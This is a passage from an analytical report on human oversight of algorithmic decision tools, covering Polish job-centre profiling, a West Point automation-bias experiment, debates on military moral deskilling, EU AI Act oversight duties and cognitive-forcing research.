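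Clerks could change any profile. According to the ministry's early figures, 49.3% of clerks had done so at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Over a longer period, the share of profiles changed was still below 4%.

One reason was the effort involved. Clerks could accept a profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification that the ministry could check later. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

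Clerks were under severe time pressure. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counselor. One understaffed office held 60 to 70 interviews a day at about seven minutes each, or about seven to eight hours in total. A clerk there who spent five minutes justifying a change would have used up most of the next person's interview. In 2015, 69% of interviews nationwide lasted no more than four minutes, or about 15 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask.

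Clerks also had an incentive to leave people in profile III, because they met some of them as rarely as twice a year but met people in profile II up to once a week. One counselor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she valued the third profile because "I don't have to take care of them". She believed many of these people could not work or did not want to, and that not having to look after them left her more time for people she could help.

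### Decisions that left no record

The low number of changes makes the clerks look more obedient than they were. They had already used their own judgment before the software produced a profile, when they chose how to phrase the questions and which answers to enter. The question about what made it hard for the person to take a job had 22 possible answers, but these did not include homelessness or a criminal record.

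Clerks dealt with homeless people in different ways. Some picked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition", while others asked more questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health. Still others decided that the person belonged in profile III and ensured that result whatever the score. These clerks overruled the system, but the count of changed profiles may not include such cases.

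Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe this as working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. A workaround can help a person whose situation doesn't fit the form, but nobody can review it or learn from it, and it can just as easily let a clerk's prejudice affect the result. The unemployed person could not catch the problem either, because clerks were advised to hide the list of answers and there was no way to appeal a profile.

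Instructions to use judgment can be harmful. The ministry's handbook, for example, let clerks change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match his answers. This encouraged them to look for dishonesty rather than for circumstances the questionnaire had missed.

In a government evaluation, 44% of job centers said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In 2018, after a challenge from the Human Rights Commissioner, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the system could use. The tribunal did not decide whether clerks had been able to supervise the algorithm. The government then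 decided to abolish profiling, and it ended in 2019.

### Why Allegheny's staff disagreed more openly

The two rates of disagreement are not directly comparable, because Allegheny's one-third covers only referrals with the mandatory label, while the Polish figure covers every profile. The agencies also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause of the gap. But the gap is very large, and several of those differences would widen it.

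Allegheny screeners spoke to callers and could read the family records that the score was supposed to summarize, so they had information that had not passed through the algorithm. Polish clerks also had information the algorithm lacked, but they had only a few minutes to gather it and often no field in which to enter it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records, and time to inspect them, helped Allegheny's staff catch the wrong scores.

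The two agencies also gave staff different messages about their authority. Allegheny presented the score as one consideration among several. Poland's ministry said clerks had the final word but also wanted every office to decide in the same way. As a result, according to AlgorithmWatch, the computer effectively made the decision in many job centers, while in others its result was only part of a broader assessment.

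Both systems burdened staff who disagreed with the algorithm, but in different ways. An Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval only when closing a referral with the mandatory label, and a supervisor who agreed shared responsibility if the decision went wrong. A Polish clerk had to justify every change, whether it gave someone more help or less, and record the reasons under her own name. A change also brought less benefit in Poland, because moving a person into profile II only let him apply for programs that might have no money left.

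In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research has concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on algorithms and has neglected their working conditions. Her study of the Polish system identifies four groups of factors that affect oversight: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Training can improve clerks' professional knowledge, but teaching them about automation bias would not have changed working conditions such as the four-minute interview.

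It is harder to say which of these conditions matters most. The ministry could have found out by dropping the written justification requirement in some job centers, lengthening interviews in others and having experienced counselors review a sample of profiles from each. Without that review, a higher rate of changes to profiles would show that clerks disagreed more often, but not whether they were right.

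## Military officers: the West Point experiment and the argument about moral skill

Soldiers identifying an aircraft may have only seconds to question a computer's result, compared with the few minutes Polish clerks had, and they can kill people by trusting a system too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems helped cause three deaths. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

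Both papers report experiments on how readily people follow advice when identifying aircraft. Philosophers have raised a separate worry that officers who leave decisions about force to machines will lose the ability to make those decisions well.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden.

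In most rounds, the cadet gave a first answer and then saw advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the teammate either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. After seeing it, the cadet could keep or change the first answer.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough to check the advice. They counted switching to follow wrong AI advice as automation bias and failing to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion.

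| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The automation bias percentages include rounds with correct advice, where this error was impossible. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3% of decisions and members of the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

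Even those figures may understate the difference between cadets and the public. The task had only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly one in ten of their correct answers and the public to abandon one in three.

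The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. About half of the advice was correct, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten pieces of good advice. The count more likely includes rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. A count like this cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

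Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary table lists much higher overall rates of switching, with no explanation, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages. Kahn and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Cadets who rely on such assurances could be misled by a system tested under the wrong conditions.

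### Whether training explains the difference

West Point says that all its cadets learn to work with AI responsibly, progressing from basic concepts to applied skills. Its academic theme for 2024–2025 was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues quote these descriptions, which cover the academy's aims but not how instructors teach cadets to question a recommendation or whether anyone tests how well the teaching works.

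The researchers suggest that this education helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The study did not randomly assign people to West Point, and the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. They also expected to use such systems in combat one day, which gave them a reason to take the task seriously.

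Effort may explain part of the gap. The public got 52% right in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, even though the practice rounds had no time limit. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but scores from five rounds are a rough measure of effort.

Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little. But the first point concerns people's ability to do the task, and the experiment measured how they respond to AI advice. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the cadets had grown used to a kind of AI that few members of the public had tried when they were surveyed.

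Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. That counts against AI lessons as the explanation, unless they taught something the survey did not measure. West Point could learn more by giving the task to new cadets and to students at an ordinary university, then repeating it each year, or by randomly choosing which cadets take their AI instruction first.

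### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn had given the researchers reason to expect that knowledge of AI would matter. Their original survey covered 9,000 adults in the nine countries, including the 702 whom the later study compared with cadets. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, and then fell to 16% for those with the most.

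They explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it. Those who know a little think they understand it but haven't learned its limits, and those who know a lot can see when to question it.

The curve comes from a statistical model in which the relevant terms are

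$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289\,B - 1.547\,B^2$$

where *p* is the chance of switching, *B* is the background index and *c* stands for everything else in the model. The first *B* term makes the curve rise and the squared term bends it back down. It peaks at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so most of them were on the rising part.

The evidence for the fall in switching at high scores is weak. The figure of 16% seems to be the curve's value at an index of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. Only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The unadjusted switching rates also rise and then fall, which gives the theory some support, although they peak at a lower score, around the average.

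Cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index. That score would put them near the peak of the fitted curve, among the people most likely to switch, but they switched less than the public. Something other than their background in AI probably explains the difference.

Switching also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not the same as automation bias. The survey's better evidence of good judgment comes from people who did poorly during practice. Of their switches between right and wrong answers, about 50% were to the right answer among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with more.

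If the curve is right, a short introductory course could make officers more trusting before further study makes them more discerning. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how anyone changes while learning.

### Vallor's argument

In the aircraft task, the shape of the wings settles the answer. An officer who has correctly identified an enemy must still decide whether to attack, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that automation threatens the ability to make this kind of decision. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), her argument runs roughly as follows:

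1. To act well in war, an officer needs moral skill, the ability to see what a situation demands and respond to it.
2. People acquire moral skill by making such decisions repeatedly and being corrected by others who already have it.
3. Automated systems increasingly make these decisions, or leave people too little time to make them.
4. Officers will therefore lose the skill or never develop it.

Virtue requires good motives and a reliable character as well as moral skill. An officer who lacks moral skill may do wrong even with the best intentions.

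Vallor does not think putting a person in charge of the machine solves the problem. A supervisor who has a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or dozens of drones to watch, practices a much narrower skill than someone who decides when to use force. A person also needs experience making such decisions to be fit to overrule the machine's. Bainbridge had made the same point about operators in automated plants.

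Vallor thinks the loss would matter even if machines made fewer mistakes. Soldiers who exercise restraint remain part of a moral community with civilians and even with their enemies, which separates war from criminal violence and makes a lasting peace easier to reach. She accepts that any reduction in civilian deaths must count in the machines' favor. An army that kept a less accurate method to protect its officers' moral skill would struggle to justify that choice to the families of the people it killed by mistake.

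In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) extends the argument to social media and robots. She also says that technology could build moral skills, though market and cultural forces do not currently favor this.

### Whether moral skill has to come from war

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor treats military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that only war can teach. Hovd argues that people learn courage and honesty long before they enlist, and that a decent person who becomes an officer has to apply those traits to new situations rather than learn new ones. Hovd adds that if only war could teach moral skill, most modern soldiers would see too little war to learn it, and civilian politicians would have no basis for judging what their armies do.

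Hovd discusses one of Vallor's own examples, Hugh Thompson. In 1968, Thompson landed his helicopter between fleeing villagers and the American soldiers who were massacring civilians at My Lai, in Vietnam. Thompson had grown up in a family that condemned racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. This background makes Hovd's explanation plausible, but we can't tell from one man's life how much his actions owed to his upbringing and how much to the army.

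Another of Hovd's examples comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of about five or six walked near Scharre's sniper team with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. The laws of war technically made her a target, but nobody on the team considered shooting her. They probably didn't need combat experience to know shooting her would be wrong. A harder decision, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many in an attack on an ammunition store, may well take practice that civilian life does not provide.

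The example weakens the claim that only war teaches moral skill, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that some military decisions need practice. But practice helps only if someone corrects mistakes, and an officer who orders a strike from far away may learn even less about the outcome than a bail judge does.

Combat can also damage the character it is supposed to form. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, treats moral injury, a lasting harm that soldiers can suffer from killing, as a deterioration of character. If that is right, sparing some soldiers from killing could protect their moral skill as well as their health.

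Vallor doubts that classrooms or simulators can replace real decisions, because they lack the moral weight of the real thing. That makes character education difficult, since on her account an officer can discuss restraint in a seminar and still lack the skill to exercise it. But if Hovd is right that recruits already have much of what they need, the seminar has the more realistic aim of helping them apply it to unfamiliar weapons and rules.

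### What a recommendation leaves to the officer

Vallor wrote mostly about weapons that select their own targets, but she also discussed a West Point algorithm for ranking the most valuable targets in a terrorist network. When a system only gives advice, a person still makes the final decision, but whether an officer still gets practice in making judgments depends on what the system advises and how much time the officer has.

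Suppose that software had flagged the girl with the goats as an enemy lookout. The software would have been right, and an officer who then asked whether to shoot would still be making the moral decision. But suppose the officer saw only a marker labeled "combatant" on a map, along with 40 others to approve within the hour. She might never learn that one of them was a child, and she would be practicing how to approve a list rather than how to make a moral decision.

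Speed and scale make the second situation more likely. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting operation that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Even if those 20 people exercise careful judgment, far fewer officers now practice this work.

Officers could spend the time they save on harder moral questions. Vallor suggests systems that point out morally important features of the battlefield, or that show soldiers how well their past decisions fit standards of honor and restraint. Such feedback would help them learn from experience, which is hard to do without correction. But commanders may use the saved time to attack more targets rather than to reflect. The Polish endoscopists showed no sign of a compensating gain when software took over some of what they had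 to watch for.

### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they argue that a commander with good judgment can use an opaque system responsibly, even though she cannot follow how it gets from input to output. She does this by getting to know its behavior, much as a handler gets to know an animal. She can also notice what it misses, such as a reason to spare an enemy soldier who is bathing, even though he is a lawful target.

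They treat judgment as something a person can run out of. A tired or overloaded commander decides badly, so she should save her judgment for the decisions that need it most. She should delegate a task to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the critical decisions and no simpler system or colleague could help.

This rule is also their main answer to deskilling, because officers who followed it would keep making most decisions themselves and so stay in practice. If a commander's judgment were a meter that ran down from 100 to 0, she should finish any day on which she had delegated something close to 0. If she had plenty left, she delegated too much and should reflect on why.

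The rule would be hard to follow because a commander would have to estimate how much judgment she has left just when she is becoming too tired to judge well. If she ends the day near 0, she has almost none left for a surprise attack that night. Rare use would also keep her from getting to know the system, unless she worked with it often in exercises.

Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure remedy if officers always delegate the same task first, which would erode their skill at it. They suggest that attention to character could turn this deskilling in technical tasks into "re-skilling" in judgment and virtue, but they give the idea only one sentence and cite Vallor for it. Vallor would probably ask how officers would acquire that judgment. If they develop it by deciding cases, relying on it more cannot make up for deciding fewer cases.

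Wood and Rebera want superiors to take decisions about opaque systems away from subordinates who lack the judgment to make them. That protects people in the short term, but it also denies the subordinates practice they need, which is a particular problem for junior officers. A superior could instead have them write down what they would do and then discuss it with them, as in the supervision that medical educators recommend.

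### Evidence on moral skill

None of these philosophers presents data on whether officers' moral skill has declined. Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question whose answer depends on how people use a technology. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls moral deskilling "a tangible threat", on the grounds that soldiers acquire military virtues by repetition on the job. This restates Vallor's premise without testing it. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, another article in the Journal of Military Ethics, examines whether deskilling is the right concept.

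The West Point experiment comes closest, and its authors describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But it measured deference in a 12-minute survey about wings and tails, and did not test whether cadets judged better or worse after working with a decision aid, or whether they would notice a moral reason to refuse a correct recommendation.

An army that introduced a targeting aid one unit at a time could test this. Before and after a unit got the aid, its officers would work through written cases without it, deciding whether to attack and explaining why. Some cases would bury a detail like the girl's age in a long report. Units still waiting for the aid would be the comparison group.

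Scoring the answers would be harder than scoring aircraft identification. Some cases could have a clear answer in law, and for the rest, experienced officers could grade the reasoning without knowing which unit it came from. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what military institutions can do than by weakening individual officers. If he is right, graders from the same army might share its blind spots, so the panel would also need people from outside that army.

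## Law: the European duty to train and empower human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty in many civilian occupations. Companies that build high-risk systems must make it possible for people to oversee them, and organizations that use those systems must appoint people who are able to oversee them. The Act would not help the officers in the last section, because it exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

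The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems and relaxed a separate rule on AI literacy.

### Who owes each duty

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. When a hospital buys polyp-detection software, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) points out that an organization can take on the provider's duties by putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system.

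| Provision | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | February 2, 2025 (current wording since July 27, 2026) |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design and supply the system so that people can oversee it effectively | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
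| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

The earlier of the two dates for high-risk systems applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, so it would probably cover the colonoscopy software. Aviation is mostly outside these articles. Instead, the Commission, the EU's executive body, must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

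If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged detection program for years, and even buy more copies, without having to appoint an overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if their design hasn't changed.

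An organization cannot avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* for consultation. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, explains that a human decision-maker does not change what a system is for, so the system stays high-risk. The Act requires oversight of such systems, and a tool that only gives advice can still be high-risk.

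### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main oversight rule. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

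- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The article mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But it requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of this bias, and a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. Awareness may not offer much protection, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

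The article also describes automation bias only as relying too much on a system's output. It does not mention cases in which the system flags nothing, like those of the British breast-screening readers, though the duty to watch for faults might cover them.

Another weakness is that the article places this duty on the provider, although the deployer controls most of the working conditions. A software company can explain its product's weaknesses, but it does not decide how much time an overseer has for each case.

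The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it separately. The suggested match could still anchor both people's judgments. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to verify each result before acting on it.

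### The overseer's legal position

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. They must appoint suitable overseers, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

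The Act defines about 70 terms, including AI literacy, but not competence, authority or support. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for smaller companies by an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organizational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart may show that someone has authority, but not that she has the competence or time to use it. In Poland, clerks had the authority to change any profile but almost never did.

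Articles 14 and 26 define the overseer's role almost entirely through other people's duties to her. The provider must give her a system she can understand and stop, and her employer must train and support her. Neither article makes her personally liable for approving a wrong result, although her contract or national law might.

The overseer does not have to be the person who decides the cases. A deployer could appoint each caseworker to oversee the scores on her own files, or one supervisor to watch the results of 20 caseworkers. With a single supervisor, the caseworkers who decide the cases are not overseers, so the guarantees of competence and training in Article 26(2) might not extend to them. The supervisor might also lose practice in deciding cases.

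None of the three articles requires anyone to practice without the system, or to test how well people decide without it. One could reasonably argue that "competence" implies an ability to judge a case independently, since an overseer who lacks that ability has no good basis for overriding a score, but the text does not say so. Even on this reading, an employer might rely on a qualification the overseer earned years earlier, before the software took over much of the work.

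### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Before July 2026, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that they must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

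According to the amending regulation, the old duty did not suit every kind of organization and created extra work, especially for smaller companies. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the new version as a pragmatic adjustment that keeps literacy mandatory.

The old rule required only best efforts, so it did not guarantee a result either. But it gave an inspector grounds to ask whether the staff knew enough. Under the new wording, an employer can answer that it took suitable measures, even if some employees learned little from them. The employer still has to consider what its staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect.

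The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Once the high-risk rules apply, appointed overseers must still have the necessary training and competence, so a deployer cannot treat the relaxed Article 4 as the standard for them. The relaxation matters more for everyone else who works with AI.

Even the old wording did little to protect professional skill. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A caseworker could be AI-literate in this sense and still be unable to tell whether a family qualifies for help.

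National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Commission had also collected more than 40 examples of literacy programs, but warned that copying one would not in itself show compliance. It wrote that advice and its *AI literacy questions and answers* for the article's old wording. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. It also requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission, to adopt recommendations with common objectives.

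The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines planned for 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. These are separate from the May 2026 drafts, which deal with what counts as a high-risk system. The amendment also added Article 26 to the provisions that the Commission's guidelines must cover. The planned guidelines could settle what "competence" and "support" mean for overseers in practice.

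### A benefits office with an eligibility score

Suppose a city's benefits office buys software that scores applicants' eligibility for housing support from 0 to 100, based on their applications. The software recommends refusing anyone who scores below 40. The office is the deployer, so it has to appoint the overseers, and it chooses three senior caseworkers.

| What the text requires | What the office could do | What the text leaves open |
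|---|---|---|
| Competence | Choose people who know the benefit rules and have decided applications themselves | How good they must be, and whether anyone tests them |
| Training | Teach them what the score measures, where it fails and how to reverse it, then have them practice on old applications with some wrong scores | How long the training lasts, and whether they repeat it |
| Authority | Let them reverse a recommendation without a manager's approval | Whether they must justify each reversal in writing |
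| Support | Give them the original documents, enough time and someone to ask about faults | How many applications each of them handles |

This training would cover everything in Article 14's list that a caseworker needs to know. The practice cases go beyond what the text requires, since it specifies no method. The office might argue that an hour-long video covering the same points also meets the requirement, and the wording does not clearly rule that out.

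One applicant is a self-employed cleaner. The income limit is €1,200 a month. In March, a client paid her €2,700 for three months of work, and the software counts it all as March income, so she scores 15. An overseer who opens the invoices can see that she earned €900 a month and reverse the recommendation. An overseer who sees only the score and the words "income above limit" will probably confirm it.

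Whether anyone opens the invoices depends largely on the workload. If the office receives 300 applications a day, each overseer has 100. In a seven-hour day, that leaves about four minutes per application, about as long as most interviews in the Polish job centers. The Act sets no maximum workload. A regulator could decide that an office with this workload does not give its overseers the necessary support, but it would have to determine how much time is enough.

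The applicant also has some protection, because the office must tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial summary, lists her rights to complain to a market surveillance authority and to get an explanation of the decision. If the explanation mentions an income of €2,700, she can point out the mistake.

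Her complaint would also give the overseer feedback, but only about one kind of error. People who receive money they do not qualify for are unlikely to complain, so the overseer might learn to be more generous without becoming more accurate.

If the office first uses the software in 2028, the duties apply at once. If the software was in use before December 2, 2027, and nobody significantly changes its design, the office has until August 2030 to comply. In either case, the office already has to support its staff's AI literacy.

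### Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He objects that these policies assume people can do the job. If people cannot reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, requiring them to oversee it does not prevent the harm it is meant to.

The rule may even make things worse, because a government can defend a flawed or controversial system by pointing out that an official always has the final word. Green argues that this lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. In the benefits example, the office could blame an overseer for refusing the cleaner, even though the company wrote the faulty income calculation and the office gave the overseer four minutes to find the error.

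Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, but Article 14 relies on a similar assumption. Bainbridge had already questioned that assumption for plant operators. Green has since stressed working conditions too. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comment to the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

Studies of professionals at work partly support Green, since most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges made worse predictions than their risk tool. But Allegheny's call screeners caught many scores that were too low, so his argument is strongest against policies that assume, without checking, that overseers can catch a tool's errors.

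He proposes instead to regulate the agency that wants to use the algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed oversight would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

For the benefits office, this could mean testing caseworkers on 200 old applications, 40 of them with wrong scores. If the caseworkers corrected only 12 of the 40, the office could not claim that they would protect applicants from the software's mistakes. It might fix the software, give the caseworkers more time and test again, or abandon the plan. The city council could then approve or reject the system knowing how many errors the caseworkers had missed.

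The Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe their arrangements for human oversight, but they do not have to show by experiment that those arrangements work, or win public approval.

Green's proposal also has weaknesses. A small office may not be able to afford a convincing trial, and caseworkers may pay more attention in a test than in everyday work. Councilors can also approve a bad system because it saves money. And evidence gathered before adoption would come from people who learned to decide without the software. If their skill declined, or new staff never acquired it, the result would no longer hold. The office would have to repeat the test from time to time, and also test people without the score to find out why performance had changed.

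### When oversight can work

Other scholars accept much of the evidence but ask what an overseer would need to succeed. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions in 2024. An overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, enough access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on her own judgment, and intentions that suit the role.

Articles 14 and 26 deal mainly with two conditions, power and access to the facts. The first includes being able to override or stop the system, and the second includes understanding its limits and interpreting its output. Self-control is harder to secure by law. A warning about automation bias may help a little, but an overseer who is tired and has 60 more files to read may know about the bias and still give in to it.

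The Act does least to address overseers' intentions. For example, training the Polish clerks to understand their algorithm would not have removed their incentive to leave people in the third profile.

An organization can use these conditions to find out why its oversight fails, which it cannot do with Green's general conclusion. But it may not have the resources to meet them. If the benefits office's three overseers needed 20 minutes per application to catch most errors, they could review only 63 of the 300 applications a day. The office would have to hire more people, let most results through unchecked or give up the time savings it bought the software for. In the last case, it would have to return to Green's question of whether to use the algorithm at all.

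Some legal scholars also value oversight because, whether or not it catches errors, it makes a particular person answerable for the outcome. The cleaner can then dispute the outcome with that person. But holding the overseer accountable is fair only if she could have decided otherwise, so this defense of oversight depends on the same conditions.

### Canada's levels of training

The AI Act applies the same duty of competence and training to every high-risk system, although providers must match the oversight measures to the risk. Canada's federal government ties training more explicitly to the stakes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact on people and communities.

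In that version, departments had no training duty for systems at the lowest level, where effects are small and easy to reverse. At the second level, they had to document the system's design and how it works. At the third, employees also had to complete training courses. At the fourth, the courses had to recur, and the department needed a way to verify that employees had completed them. A person had to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

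Canadian officials therefore knew more clearly than their European counterparts when a course was compulsory and when staff had to repeat it. Repetition is useful because software changes and people forget. But an employee could attend every year without anyone checking whether she can spot a wrong recommendation or decide an application without the software's advice.

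## Working arrangements that keep people deciding for themselves

Courses and legal duties can leave most of a professional's working day unchanged. An employer can change when staff see a recommendation, who else looks at the case, whether some cases are tests, and how often the software is off. All of these changes take staff time. Researchers have mostly tested whether they improve immediate decisions, and have rarely checked whether they preserve skill.

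### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can hide its recommendation until people have entered their own answer. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds on 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested both, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. With cognitive forcing, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. Others worked without AI. The results for picking the ingredient were:

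| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions and, judging from the averages, accuracy on those fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People seem to have resisted some good advice along with the bad. The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

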